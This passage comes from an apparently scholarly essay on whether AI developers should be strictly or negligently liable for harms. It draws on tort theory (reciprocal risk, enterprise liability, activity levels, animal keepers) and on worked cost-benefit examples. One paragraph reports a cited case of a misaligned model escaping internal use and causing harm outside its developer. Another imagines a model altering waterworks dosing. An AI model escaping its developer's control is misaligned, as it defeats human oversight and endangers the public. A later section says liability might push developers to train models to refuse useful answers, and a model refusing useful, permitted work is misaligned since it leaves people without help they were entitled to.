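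This objection would also count against negligence law, since courts have to estimate risks when they decide whether somebody was negligent, and against insurance, since insurers price dog bites and car crashes from incomplete information. A rough estimate is enough to show that a blasting firm imposes far more risk on the families next door than they impose on it. Hurd's point has force in closer cases, and Fletcher himself supplies some of the best examples. He asks whether crop dusting becomes a reciprocal risk only when everyone in the community does it, or when half of them do. He is fairly confident that the risk of keeping a dog offsets the risk of keeping a cat, but less confident that riding a bicycle offsets driving a car, or that playing baseball in the street offsets hunting quail in the woods. He concludes that lawyers must use judgement, and some metaphor, to decide which risks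 are alike.

The choice of group can determine whether a risk counts as reciprocal. A careful driver imposes a reciprocal risk on other drivers but a one-sided risk on people who only walk, and Fletcher accepts that motoring as a whole imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians. He also suggests that careless drivers might impose reciprocal risks on one another. Hurd observes that large cars endanger small ones more than the reverse, so even "drivers" may be too broad a group.

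Whether risks are reciprocal also depends on the period over which they are counted. While Ann is crossing the road in front of Bill's car, she is no danger to him. Over a year in which both of them drive and walk about equally, the risks even out. Over a lifetime, a child too young to drive will probably come to endanger pedestrians herself, but a child killed by a car at six never will. Lengthening the period makes more risks look reciprocal, until almost nobody has a claim. A sensible limit would be to count only risks that the victim was already creating or could confidently be expected to create, because it is unfair for her to lose her claim over a risk she may never impose on anybody.

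### Avoiding the danger and sharing the gains

Even a plainly one-sided risk may not justify liability. In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2014) looks for a moral basis for Fletcher's principle in fairness, standing and causation, and finds none compelling. Slavny argues that two other considerations override the principle: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the activity are distributed.

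Some cases suggest that creating a one-sided risk may not be enough to justify strict liability. Suppose a farmer moves his mink to a field beside a quarry where blasting has gone on for decades. The quarry endangers the mink and faces no risk from them, but the farmer could have chosen another field. Or suppose a firm blasts away an overhanging cliff that was about to bury a village, and a stone breaks a villager's window. The firm created a one-sided risk, but mainly for the villagers' benefit.

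Surgeons, for example, impose risks on patients who impose none in return, yet a patient injured by careful surgery recovers no damages. Sanders, Kugler and colleagues mention this difficulty for Fletcher in *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* (2014) and reply that the patient has consented to the risks of careful treatment. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the patient's choice, which is not part of the comparison of risks.

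In the ordinary blasting case, every consideration favours the neighbours. They endanger nobody, they cannot easily move their houses, and the profit goes to the firm. That makes it hard to tell whether the one-sidedness of the risk matters in itself or only indicates that the victims had no choice and little to gain. Slavny concludes that the principle should be abandoned altogether, which is a stronger claim than these examples support. They show that other reasons can outweigh the one-sidedness of a risk, but it may still be a reason for strict liability.

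### What people think of faultless accidents

Sanders and his co-authors also tested whether one-sidedness affects what people think is fair. In the experiment that isolates it best, 256 adults recruited online each read one story about a careful man whose tyre bursts on a hidden spike. He loses control and hits a cyclist, whose medical bills come to about $15,000. The man is driving a pickup truck in some versions and riding a bicycle in others. Among people who read about the truck, 63% would make him or his company pay at least part of the bill, compared with 42% for the bicycle. The average award to the victim was 44% of the bill for the truck and 24% for the bicycle. Hardly anyone thought the man had been careless. Of those who would make him pay, 84% gave as a reason that he had caused the accident.

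People were more willing to make a careful man pay when he had been the more dangerous party, as Fletcher would expect. But Fletcher would not expect four people in ten to make one careful cyclist pay for hitting another. Many of them wanted to split the cost, which tort law does not allow when nobody was at fault.

In a further experiment, 235 adults each read about one of three traffic accidents or about a chemical spill. In the spill, which was loosely based on a real case, a valve on a railway tank car fails because of a hidden defect, although the railway had inspected it that day. The car leaks a toxic chemical, and the fumes send a man working in his cellar to hospital. Half the participants gave their own opinion. Sanders and colleagues asked the other half to imagine being jurors, and told them that American courts hold people liable in such cases only for negligence. The table shows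 the percentage who would make the careful party pay some or all of the damages.

| Accident | Own opinion | As jurors told the negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist hits cyclist | 46% | 7% |
| Private pickup hits cyclist | 58% | 13% |
| Company pickup hits cyclist | 43% | 17% |
| Chemical leaks from tank car | 83% | 44% |

The spill stands out in both columns, but probably only partly because the risk was one-sided. The story also involves a large company and a frightening substance. Although the story was written to rule out carelessness, 41% of its readers thought the railway was not entirely innocent, compared with at most 7% who thought this of the careful party in any of the traffic stories. Among people who gave their own opinion and considered the careful party innocent, 62% would charge the railway and nearly as many, 59%, would charge the driver of the private pickup. A gap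 remained among the jurors, where 30% of those who thought the railway innocent would still charge it, compared with 8% to 15% in the traffic stories. The experiment also found no significant difference between the trucks and the bicycle, so the earlier result needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

### Non-users, rivals and people abroad

Several scholars have applied Fletcher's idea to AI. In *The AI Accident Network*, Lior combines it with network theory to analyse who should be liable. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) lists nonreciprocal risk among scholars' reasons for recommending strict liability for AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting and to keeping a tiger.

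The comparison with keeping a tiger fits best for someone who never uses AI. Suppose she is one of the people who fell ill when a model changed the dosing at the town's waterworks. She imposed no risk on the developer, and avoiding AI did not protect her. But the risk must also exceed the background level. A model that sorts letters at the town hall also imposes a one-sided risk on her, that a letter will be lost, but that risk is too small to justify the comparison.

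The developer might plead compulsion or ignorance, which Fletcher treats as excuses. Pressure from competitors is not compulsion in his sense, because the risk of losing customers is not comparable to being held at gunpoint. Ignorance is a better plea, since nobody foresaw the change in the dosing. The irrigation company in Utah was excused for not foreseeing what the mink would do, even though it knew that blasting was dangerous. But frightened mink have little to do with why people fear blasting, whereas unintended behaviour is one of the main reasons people fear frontier models. If a court did accept the excuse, the woman would still, on Fletcher's view, have a better claim to public help than someone hurt by an ordinary background risk.

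Rival developers, unlike the town, impose risks on each other. If two companies train similar models with similar care, each endangers the other's computers about equally, and Fletcher's treatment of mid-air collisions suggests that negligence is the right rule between them. A company that took far greater risks than its rivals would be liable to them for negligence. This does not affect what either company owes the town.

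More developers, including some outside the United States, will probably acquire models with dangerous capabilities, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan expects in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That may matter for the legal requirement that an activity be uncommon, but everyone else would still bear the risk without imposing a similar one in return. In the same way, a householder surrounded by ten blasting firms is worse off than a householder near one, and still imposes no such risk on the firms.

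People in countries that have no frontier developers face a risk that is at least as one-sided. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that cross-border harms are built into the way companies supply AI, and that countries differ greatly in their capacity to develop and oversee it. A farmer in a country without either capacity can neither impose a similar risk nor vote for the people who regulate the developer. Only his inability to impose a similar risk matters under Fletcher's theory, which gives a blaster's neighbour a claim even if he voted in the election whose winners allowed the blasting. The farmer's lack of a vote is relevant to Slavny's question of whether he could have avoided the risk.

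Fletcher framed his principle as a right of individuals "in society". Even if the farmer and the developer do not share a society, it would be strange for the farmer to lose the right to equal security because the danger came from further away. Offsetting that danger against other risks that the farmer's country imposes on the developer's, such as pollution, would repeat the mistake of counting the goldfish owner's tractor. It would also count risks against the farmer that the farmer may have no part in imposing.

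### Using a model and building one

A daily user of AI looks more like a driver, who imposes risks on other drivers similar to those they impose on him. Suppose a thousand businesses let AI agents place orders and negotiate with one another, and any of these agents might occasionally damage another firm's records. If the businesses use similar agents on a similar scale, the risks they impose on one another are roughly equal, and Fletcher would leave each business to bear its own losses from careful use. If nearly everyone ran such agents, the risks of ordinary use might become background risks, as the risks of keeping pets have.

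But the user in this example imposes a risk by running an agent, and the developer imposes a different one by building and releasing the model. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes imposes hardly any risk on anybody, and no risk of a failure at the waterworks. She helps pay for the model's development, but that doesn't make the risk hers. If it did, a blasting firm's customers would count as blasters, and a neighbour who had once hired the firm would lose his claim when a rock from somebody else's site later came through his roof.

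Some of the developer's risks arise before a model has any outside users. Ramakrishnan points out that frontier companies run their most powerful models internally, largely to speed up their own research, and that this could cause serious harm. Ramakrishnan also refers to the first known case in which a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, escaped from internal use and caused trouble outside the company. This kind of risk is not reciprocal, however enthusiastic the public is about AI, because the public cannot use a model that the company has not released.

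With released models, it is harder to say who imposed the risk. A waterworks that chooses to let a model control its chemical dosing also imposes a risk on the town, and the developer's share of that risk depends on how the accident happened. Fletcher thinks it fair that a pedestrian injured by a defective car may sue the manufacturer, which will pass the cost on to motorists through the price of cars, because motoring as a whole endangers people who are not motorists. Making AI developers pay could likewise charge users, through the price of the model, for the danger that its use creates for non-users. This argument weakens as more people become users, but only for risks that users impose on one another.

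The daily user differs from the woman who never uses AI mainly because the user benefits from the model and could stop using it. These may be good reasons to treat her differently when the model gives her bad advice, although neither shows that she endangers the developer. They matter much less if the user lives in the same town as the other woman and falls ill from the same contaminated water, since cancelling her subscription would not have kept the water clean.

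## Whether those who profit from a danger should pay for its accidents

Fletcher compares the risks that people impose on one another, without asking who gains from them. The English Court of Appeal treated that gain as central in *Powell v Fall* (1880). Sparks from a steam traction engine on a public road had set fire to a haystack in a neighbouring field, although the driver had taken reasonable care. The defendant conceded that he would ordinarily be liable, and the court found no statute that exempted him, so he had to pay.

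Lord Justice Bramwell's reasoning applies to far more than traction engines. If the owner of a dangerous machine earns enough from it to pay for the damage it does, he should pay. If he doesn't earn enough, the machine "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

This argument combines a claim about fairness, that the owner of the haystack should not bear a loss so that somebody else can profit, with a claim about waste, that nobody should run a machine that destroys more than it earns. An AI developer might be able to show that its system earns more than it destroys and still have no good answer to the claim about fairness.

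### Accidents as a regular cost of business

Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, develops the fairness argument for enterprise liability, the principle that a business should bear the accident costs typical of its activity. Keating starts from an 1897 lecture by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes observed that tort law had grown up around isolated wrongs such as assaults and slanders, while the courts of his day mostly handled accidents from railways, factories and similar businesses.

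Keating thinks strict liability is fairer than negligence when two assumptions hold. Accidents must be a regular by-product of a planned activity, like the injuries from bursting Coke bottles, and the business must be able to spread the cost of these accidents among the people who benefit from the activity, by earning less profit or charging higher prices. Under strict liability, a railway remains free to run its trains, and the few people they injure do not have to bear the cost of everyone else's travel.

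American judges have often reasoned this way. Henry Friendly wrote in 1968 that a business "cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents" characteristic of its activities. Keating also cites James Henderson, who studied product liability opinions and found that judges appealed to fairness more than to efficiency, especially when the two conflicted. However, the judges found it harder to explain why a result was fair than why it was efficient.

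Keating (2000) argues in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* that it is unfair for a business to keep the gains from an activity and leave strangers with the injuries. He thinks it equally unfair for thousands of people to gain a little from an activity while a handful of them bear all the costs of its accidents. Ideally, in his view, people would share those costs in proportion to what they gain. The philosopher Joel Feinberg had earlier called this the benefit principle.

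Fletcher objects that spreading losses has no place in tort law, because liability should depend on what people have done rather than who they are. A rich passer-by could absorb the cost of an injury too. Keating agrees that liability must depend on what people have done, but says enterprise liability meets this condition. A railway must pay because it injured somebody in the course of its business, which is not true of the passer-by.

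Both assumptions hold for the small mistakes that a widely used AI model makes often. The change in dosing at the waterworks is harder to treat as a regular cost, because nothing like it had happened before. The second assumption also fails if the harm is so large that paying for it would bankrupt the company.

### What a blaster gains from his neighbours' risk

Another way to connect profit with liability is to treat damages as a remedy for unjust enrichment, a gain that it would be unfair to keep because it came at someone else's expense. Hurd reads Fletcher's theory this way and compares it with *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota case of 1910. A crew kept their ship tied to a dock, which saved the ship but damaged the less valuable dock. This was reasonable, but the court made the shipowner pay because he had saved his own property at the dock owner's expense.

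A blasting firm, by contrast, gains nothing when a stone goes through a neighbour's roof. Similarly, Hurd says that an airline does not use the people on the ground to cushion a crash. She concludes that the gain must come from carrying on the activity while other people bear the risk. That gain begins before anyone is hurt, so she thinks Fletcher's theory leads to taxes on risk.

Unjust enrichment also doesn't easily explain how much the blaster should pay. If a firm makes $10,000 on a job and does $50,000 of damage, giving up its profit would leave the householder $40,000 short. If it lost money on the job, it would have no profit to give up. A defender could reply that the firm's real gain is what it saved by leaving the risk with its neighbours. In the earlier example of a firm working near 100 houses, that saving was $5,000 a year, which is also what the firm would expect to pay under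 strict liability.

But the two amounts match only on average. In the year of an accident, the firm has saved $5,000 and the householder has lost $50,000. Unjust enrichment therefore gives a better reason for charging the firm for the risk than for compensating this householder in full. Keating's argument avoids this problem because it requires only that the firm carry on the activity for gain and that such accidents come with the activity.

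### When victims gain and customers pay

People harmed by blasting may also benefit from it, as a blaster might object, but that benefit justifies charging them only a share of the damage. Suppose a new tunnel is worth $100 to each of a town's 10,000 residents, and digging it does $50,000 of damage to one resident's house. She would be $49,900 worse off if she bore the loss alone, whereas if all the residents shared it equally, each would pay $5 and still be $95 better off.

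The objection has more force when the victim receives much of the benefit, like the villager whose window broke when the firm removed the overhanging cliff. It also shows that strict liability does not always charge everyone who gains. If the tunnel brings more trade to a nearby hotel, the hotel's owner benefits without paying the blasting firm. Sharing the cost in proportion to benefit would require the hotel to contribute, perhaps through a local tax. Keating's principle therefore shows that the injured resident should not pay the whole cost, but not that the firm and its customers always should.

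Another objection is that the firm's customers, not its owners, end up paying. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains how this happens with taxis. If competing taxi drivers must compensate every pedestrian they injure, however carefully they drive, they will raise their fares by the expected cost of those injuries, so their passengers will pay for the accidents.

Keating wants passengers to share the cost of taxi accidents through slightly higher fares, since they also benefit from the taxis. He cites *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), a New Jersey asbestos case in which the court thought the costs of product accidents should fall on manufacturers, distributors and the buyers who profit from using the product. Passengers choose to make the journeys they pay for, while a pedestrian whose leg is broken by a taxi may get no benefit from it.

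Prices are still an imperfect way to match costs to benefits. If passengers can easily take a bus, taxi owners may be unable to raise fares enough to cover the cost of accidents and may have to accept lower profits. Free users of a chatbot pay nothing, so the developer's investors and paying customers may have to cover the harm caused by free use. Leaving the cost with the victims is a worse match, though, particularly if they never use the model.

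### How much of an activity to carry on

Higher fares also matter to Shavell, but for another reason. They lead people to take fewer taxi rides, so fewer pedestrians get hurt. He judges a liability rule by the total benefits people get from their activities, minus the cost of accidents and the cost of preventing them, and explicitly sets aside whether the resulting distribution is fair.

A negligence rule gives a driver a reason to drive carefully, but not to drive less. Suppose he could make four trips a week, worth $10, $6, $3 and $1 to him after his own costs, and each trip causes an expected $2 of harm to pedestrians however carefully he drives. Under negligence he makes all four, because he owes nothing if he drives carefully. Their total value is $20 and the expected harm is $8, a net gain of $12. Under strict liability he gives up the last trip, because it is worth $1 to him and he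 would expect to pay $2 in damages for it. The net gain rises to $13.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of car. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, notes that a heavy car is more likely than a light one to kill a pedestrian it hits, even when driven just as carefully. Courts do not treat owning a heavy car as negligent, and they would struggle to judge how much each owner values the extra space. Strict liability leaves that judgement to the owner, who knows what the space is worth to him and would have to pay for the extra harm. Weil describes negligence liability as effectively a subsidy for dangerous activities that people carry out with reasonable care.

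A negligence rule can also make an activity too small. In an example that Weil quotes, a factory can earn $1,000 while its pollution does $110 of damage, or expand and earn $1,100 while doing $130 of damage. A taller chimney would prevent all the damage and costs $120. A court that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent will require the chimney only if the factory expands. The factory therefore stays small and goes on polluting. If it had to pay for the damage, it would expand and build the chimney, because that would leave it with $980, while staying small would leave it with $890.

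Shavell's argument is strongest when the victims are strangers to the business. Restaurant customers who know the risk of food poisoning can eat out less often, though under a negligence rule they will eat out too often if they underestimate it. Someone who lives next to a blasting site cannot reduce the danger by buying less of anything. AI users are like the restaurant customers if they know how often a model makes mistakes, but people who merely drink the town's water are more like the blaster's neighbours.

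Victims' own activities can also matter. Under strict liability, a careful pedestrian has no reason to walk less, since the driver must pay for any injury. Under negligence she has that reason, but the driver has no such reason to drive less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on the harm and on how careful each party was can solve both problems, because doing so would require each party to bear the whole loss. The better rule controls whichever activity matters more. For blasting, this favours strict liability, since it is easier to reduce the blasting than to make the neighbours spend less time at home.

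### The leaking tank car

Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, limited this argument in a case about a chemical spill. According to an earlier ruling by District Judge Moran, a railway tank car was carrying acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, between two American Cyanamid plants when it leaked in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs. Between 2,000 and 4,000 gallons escaped, and about 3,000 people had to leave the area temporarily. The railroad that owned the yard sued American Cyanamid, the chemical's manufacturer.

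The Stanford law professor Sykes recounts that a trial court imposed strict liability for shipping a hazardous chemical in bulk through a residential area. Judge Posner reversed that decision for the Seventh Circuit in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990). He accepted that strict liability can encourage companies to move, change or reduce a dangerous activity. But he thought this was useful mainly when care cannot prevent the accidents, and ordinary care in maintaining a tank car can prevent a leak. The railroad also had not shown that it was practical to send such chemicals around major cities, where many railway lines meet. Negligence liability therefore seemed adequate to him.

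*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) gives reasons to doubt this conclusion. Safe rail transport depends on staff training, train speed, the sealing of tank cars, the location of yards and many other things that a court cannot easily check. A railway that had to pay for every accident would have a reason to improve all of them. If the price of transport rose, shipping could also fall without a new route around Chicago, because some customers would buy chemicals from a nearer supplier or switch to a safer substance.

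Shavell also disputes Posner's view that strict liability would do little to reduce common activities because they are likely to be especially valuable. An activity may have a high total value because many people do it. The owner of a pet snake may enjoy it as much as another person enjoys a poodle. Even someone who values driving very highly can give up one unnecessary trip. Similarly, a developer might delay one release or withhold one capability if it had to pay for the resulting harm, even if AI were enormously valuable overall.

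Posner's limit still matters because strict liability adds less where reasonable care removes almost all of the danger. The argument about activity levels would be weak if the best available testing left only a trivial chance of serious harm from a frontier model. It is much stronger if developers can test carefully and still not know whether a model will do something dangerous.

### When other people receive some of the benefit

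The comparison of negligence with strict liability changes if an activity has externalised benefits, meaning benefits for which nobody pays the business. Shavell gives the example of a railway that starts to serve a town. The railway cannot charge each passenger exactly what the journey is worth to him, so the town may gain more from the service than the railway earns.

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to release a new model. The company expects to gain $60 million. Other people would receive benefits worth $50 million without paying for them, and the model would cause outsiders $80 million in expected harm, which reasonable precautions cannot reduce any further. The release would produce a net gain of $30 million.

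Under negligence, the company owes nothing as long as it takes reasonable care, so it releases the model. (This assumes the court does not regard the release itself as careless.) Under strict liability, the company expects to gain 60 and pay 80. It would lose 20, so it does not release the model, and society misses a net gain of 30. If the government adds a subsidy of 50 for the externalised benefit, the company expects to gain 30 overall and releases the model.

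Now suppose the externalised benefit is only 10. The release would make society worse off by 10, since 60 + 10 − 80 = −10. Under negligence the company still releases the model, because it pays for none of the harm. Under strict liability it doesn't, and a subsidy of 10 is too small to change its decision.

| Rule | Externalised benefit of 50 | Externalised benefit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Release, with a net gain of 30 | Release, with a net loss of 10 |
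| Strict liability | No release, so society misses a gain of 30 | No release, so society avoids a loss of 10 |
| Strict liability and a matching subsidy | Release, with a net gain of 30 | No release, so society avoids a loss of 10 |

In this example, strict liability alone gives the wrong result whenever the externalised benefit is more than 20, and negligence gives the wrong result whenever it is less. The subsidy solves the problem only if the government estimates that benefit correctly. If it paid 50 when the real benefit was 10, the company would release the model and society would lose 10.

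Bramwell's test fails when the externalised benefit is 50, because the model does more damage than its owner can pay for out of the rewards, yet suppressing it would make the public worse off. His test works only if the owner receives most of what the machine is worth to everybody.

Most businesses must decide how much of an activity to do, as in Shavell's own example of a firm that does blasting. Each job causes $5,000 of harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefit, so the firm should ideally pay the difference of $4,000. Under strict liability it pays $5,000 and does somewhat too little blasting, while under negligence it pays nothing and does too much. Which mistake is worse depends on the size of the harm and the benefit, and on how many customers would respond to a change in price. Shavell avoids both mistakes by combining strict liability with a subsidy of $1,000 per job.

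### Why general-purpose AI makes the objection stronger

Ramakrishnan thinks externalised benefits, meaning those a developer isn't paid for, count against strict liability for AI, and most heavily for general-purpose models. A company can foresee the main uses of a model that only diagnoses diseases or drives cars. But a general-purpose model, like the internet, has so many uses that its developer is especially unlikely to be paid for all the good the model does. For instance, if a model helps a doctor recognise a rare disease, the patient's recovery is worth far more than the developer earns from answering the doctor's question.

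Ramakrishnan quotes *Powell v Fall* as a possible reply and rejects it. One reason is that liability can drive valuable products from the market. He thinks this has probably happened with vaccines, whose makers could not afford the lawsuits. Another is that liability affects which markets a company enters, as well as whether it develops AI at all. Some chatbot users have mental health problems, so a company that offers a chatbot to the public may face more claims than one that sells AI to businesses. Strict liability could push developers towards business customers even if a public chatbot would do more good. Negligence would reduce this distortion but not remove it.

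Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can control activity levels. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argued that negligence cannot deal with failures that no known precaution would prevent, because a court could not identify anything the developer should have done differently. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find the decision to release the model negligent. Courts have held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

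If a court applied this approach accurately to the worked example, negligence would give the right result in both cases. Releasing the model would be reasonable when the externalised benefit was 50 and negligent when it was 10. In the second case the company would expect to pay for the harm, so it would not release the model. But the court would need to estimate the externalised benefit, which is the same figure the government needs to set a subsidy. Courts already decide whether some products are too dangerous to sell, as Ramakrishnan points out, but they will find it much harder to decide whether the benefits of a general-purpose model are worth 50 or 10.

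Shavell and Weil reply that harms and benefits should be dealt with separately. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests paying for beneficial AI development through grants, tax credits and prizes, and notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. Letting companies leave the cost of their accidents with the victims is also a subsidy, but Weil thinks it is badly targeted.

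The worked example supports Weil, because negligence relieves the company of 80 in costs whether the model's benefit to others is 50 or 10. If two careful companies release equally useful models, the company with the more dangerous model receives the larger subsidy. Weil adds that strict liability need not stop a useful project, because developers may be able to reduce the danger without losing much of the benefit. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence generally requires only established ones.

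### Why a subsidy might leave a model over-cautious

Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could work out the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. His more original objection is that even a correct total subsidy would not give the developer the right incentives about how its model should answer particular questions.

Suppose a doctor describes some unusual symptoms to a model, which can either suggest a diagnosis or decline to answer. On average, answering earns the developer $1 more than declining and gives patients $100 of benefit that the developer isn't paid for. Some of the suggestions are reasonable but wrong, and the harm they cause averages $20 per answer. Answering therefore produces a net gain of $81. But a strictly liable developer loses an average of $19 each time the model answers, so it has a reason to train the model to decline. A general grant of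 a billion dollars would not remove this reason, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered.

Under negligence, by contrast, the developer would be liable only if it was unreasonable to let the model answer. Since answering does much more good than harm, the developer could allow it without expecting to pay. Negligence may also cause some excessive caution, because courts make mistakes and even successful defendants have legal costs. Ramakrishnan accepts this, but thinks judges can limit it by dismissing weak claims early.

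Shavell could reply that his subsidy pays the blasting firm $1,000 for each job rather than giving it a general grant. The equivalent for the AI company would be $100 for each answer of this kind. A public health service might manage this for medical diagnosis, where it could check the results, but any government seems unlikely to do the same for every useful answer a model might give. Ramakrishnan thinks a legislature is unlikely to create such a detailed system, and that running it would take great expertise.

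This is a convincing argument against making developers strictly liable for every harm to which an answer contributes. It is less convincing against a rule limited to exceptionally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens without human help, because a narrower rule puts fewer useful answers at risk. That rule would give developers no new reason to make their models cautious about ordinary medical questions. It might still make the models too cautious about biology, where the same knowledge can help people develop vaccines. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw a clear line around the dangerous capabilities, and he also raises doctrinal objections to the narrower rule.

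### The same total with different losers

When the externalised benefit is 50, the company releases the model both under negligence and under strict liability with a matching subsidy. The net gain is 30 in both cases, but different people receive it. The table assumes that the people who receive the externalised benefit also pay for the subsidy through their taxes.

| Group | Negligence | Strict liability and a subsidy of 50 |
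|---|---|---|
| The company | +60 | +30 |
| People who benefit without paying | +50 | 0 |
| People the model harms | −80 | 0 |
| Everyone together | +30 | +30 |

Much of the dispute between Ramakrishnan, Shavell and Weil concerns efficiency. They disagree about whether strict liability would suppress useful models, whether courts can judge an activity as a whole, and whether a government could pay for the right benefits. These are mostly factual questions, and evidence from other industries could help to answer them. But agreement on all the facts would not settle whether the people the model harms should bear a loss of 80, as in the first column, or nothing, as in the second.

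The economic argument for strict liability does not require the company to compensate anyone. If it had to pay 80 to the government instead, it would have the same reason to hold back a dangerous model. Compensation has the practical advantage of giving victims a reason to bring claims, which helps the courts discover harm. Keating's argument, however, requires that the victims receive the money.

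Ramakrishnan says the loss of externalised benefits is troubling even for people who base tort law on individual rights. He thinks a court may refuse compensation to some injured people because granting it would harm others by suppressing a valuable activity. But he objects to making a plaintiff with a good claim bear extra legal costs so that the public can learn more about a company's conduct. He thinks this would use her for other people's benefit.

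The distinction is hard to maintain without first deciding who has a right to compensation. Someone who falls ill because of a carefully tested model also suffers so that others can benefit from it. A court that refuses her compensation takes nothing from her if she has no right to it, but if Keating is right that the people who benefit owe it to her, she too is subsidising the public against her will.

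But fairness does not require the company to pay the whole cost. In the example, people outside the company receive 50 of the benefit, so they might reasonably pay some of it. A subsidy slightly larger than 20 would make the release worthwhile for the company, while leaving the victims fully compensated and the public with a net gain of almost 30. Ramakrishnan notes that a subsidy paid after an accident would amount to a public compensation scheme for people injured by AI. He sees a case for such a scheme, but doubts that it should require victims to sue first or cover only injuries caused by AI.

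Without a subsidy or a public scheme, courts must choose between two imperfect rules. Ramakrishnan would have them avoid strict liability until one exists. That may well be efficient if the externalised benefits are large, but it leaves the victims to pay for benefits that go to other people. Some of them will never have used the model, and its developer's inability to collect payment from everyone it helped is a poor reason to leave victims with the cost.

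## Wild animals, and machines that act on their own

A blaster chooses when to set off each charge and can clear the street first, but a tiger's keeper cannot choose when it attacks, or whom. This suggests that one reason for strict liability is that the keeper has put other people within reach of something that moves by itself and does not respond to them as a person would. This reason does not depend on who profits or on how two people's risks compare.

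### Wolves, dogs and a friendly ram

Courts apply different rules to wild and domestic animals. Under the Restatement (Third), strict liability covers tigers and any other kind of animal that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The individual animal's temperament is irrelevant. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, gives the example of a farmer whose pet wolf escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens. The farmer must pay for them even if the wolf had always been tame.

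The owner of a dog or a cow is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and only if those tendencies caused the harm. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence. A decision collected by the Animal Legal & Historical Center allows a victim to succeed without proving that the owner knew of an earlier unprovoked attack, so the owner of a dog that lunges at every visitor may have had reason to know it was dangerous.

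The two rules differ in what warns the owner of the danger. A keeper who knows his animal is a wolf already knows why it is dangerous. Long experience suggests that most dogs are safe, so courts ask what the owner knew about the particular dog.

The Washington Court of Appeals' *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015) shows how hard the rule for domestic animals can be on a victim. Rodney MacHugh bought a young ram, the friendliest of three that the seller had bottle-fed, and kept it on land belonging to his friend Jay Rhodes, who used to pet it. Some weeks later, after MacHugh had put ewes in the pasture, the ram knocked Rhodes down and butted him for as much as half an hour, until a neighbour distracted it. Rhodes, who was 82, had a concussion, five broken ribs, and a broken breastbone and shoulder. He would not accuse his friend of carelessness, and asked the court to make owners of rams strictly liable,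 arguing that everyone knows rams are dangerous.

The court refused to impose strict liability. It reasoned that rams are more dangerous than ewes, but that this is normal for rams, and the temper that makes them dangerous is linked to their usefulness for breeding. Owners must take more care with a ram than with a ewe, but they are liable only if they fail to take that care. The court declined to follow a comment in the Restatement (Third) that invites judges to consider strict liability for especially dangerous breeds or sexes, without proof of what the owner knew about the individual animal.

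Rhodes might well have won in England if the keeper knew that rams become aggressive among ewes. The UK Parliament's *Animals Act 1971* makes a keeper strictly liable for harm caused by traits he knew about, even if they are normal for the species, as long as the species normally shows them only at particular times or in particular circumstances.

### Handing a task to something that cannot care

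In *Just Strict Liability* (2022), the law professor Cristina Tilley tries to explain why using something unresponsive could wrong other people even when doing so is reasonable. She starts from how people ordinarily avoid hurting one another. For example, a driver sees a child playing beside the road, realises that children run after balls, and slows down. Tilley calls these steps sensing, contextualising and acting. Negligence law holds people liable for doing any of them badly.

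Someone who hands a whole task to a nonhuman thing gives up the chance to exercise care while it is carried out. Once a blaster has detonated the charge, the expanding gas cannot recognise a house in its path and change course. Tilley thinks the blaster wrongs the people he injures, even if explosives were a sensible choice and rarely do damage, because he decided in advance that those people would not receive a human being's care. On this view strict liability repairs a wrong, so its defenders do not have to explain why an innocent person should pay.

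The rule against spring guns, which fire automatically at intruders, supports Tilley. Under the Restatement (Second), someone who wanders onto another's land by mistake is entitled to the chance that a person present would realise the mistake, and a spring gun removes that chance. But the owner of a spring gun intends it to shoot people, whereas a blaster does not intend to hurt anyone, so the rule may reflect the owner's purpose as much as his absence.

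Tilley's practical test is whether a tool assists a person or replaces one. She would apply negligence if it assists, because a human can still take care, and strict liability if it replaces the human. Early judges reasoned similarly about cars, which plaintiffs had compared to dynamite and ferocious animals. A Georgia court answered that the danger lay in the ferocity of the drivers. Tilley would likewise apply negligence to the Detroit police, who arrested the wrong man after facial recognition software suggested him, because officers still decided whether to make the arrest. She would apply strict liability to a New York housing complex where such software controlled the doors and sometimes locked out residents.

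The line between assisting and replacing is less clear than these examples suggest. An Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object. Tilley treats this as a case of replacement, yet Uber had put a human operator in the car to take over in an emergency, and the operator braked too late. The Detroit officers also added little care of their own before the arrest. A better test would be whether somebody could realistically notice the danger and intervene in time. Otherwise a company could claim that any machine merely assists by assigning someone to watch it.

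Tilley's argument also does not fit the tiger, because a tiger in a private zoo does no job that its keeper would otherwise have done himself. Keeping the tiger is objectionable simply because it exposes the neighbours to something that the keeper cannot reliably direct and that takes no account of them. That reason also applies to explosives, and it does not require anyone to have delegated anything.

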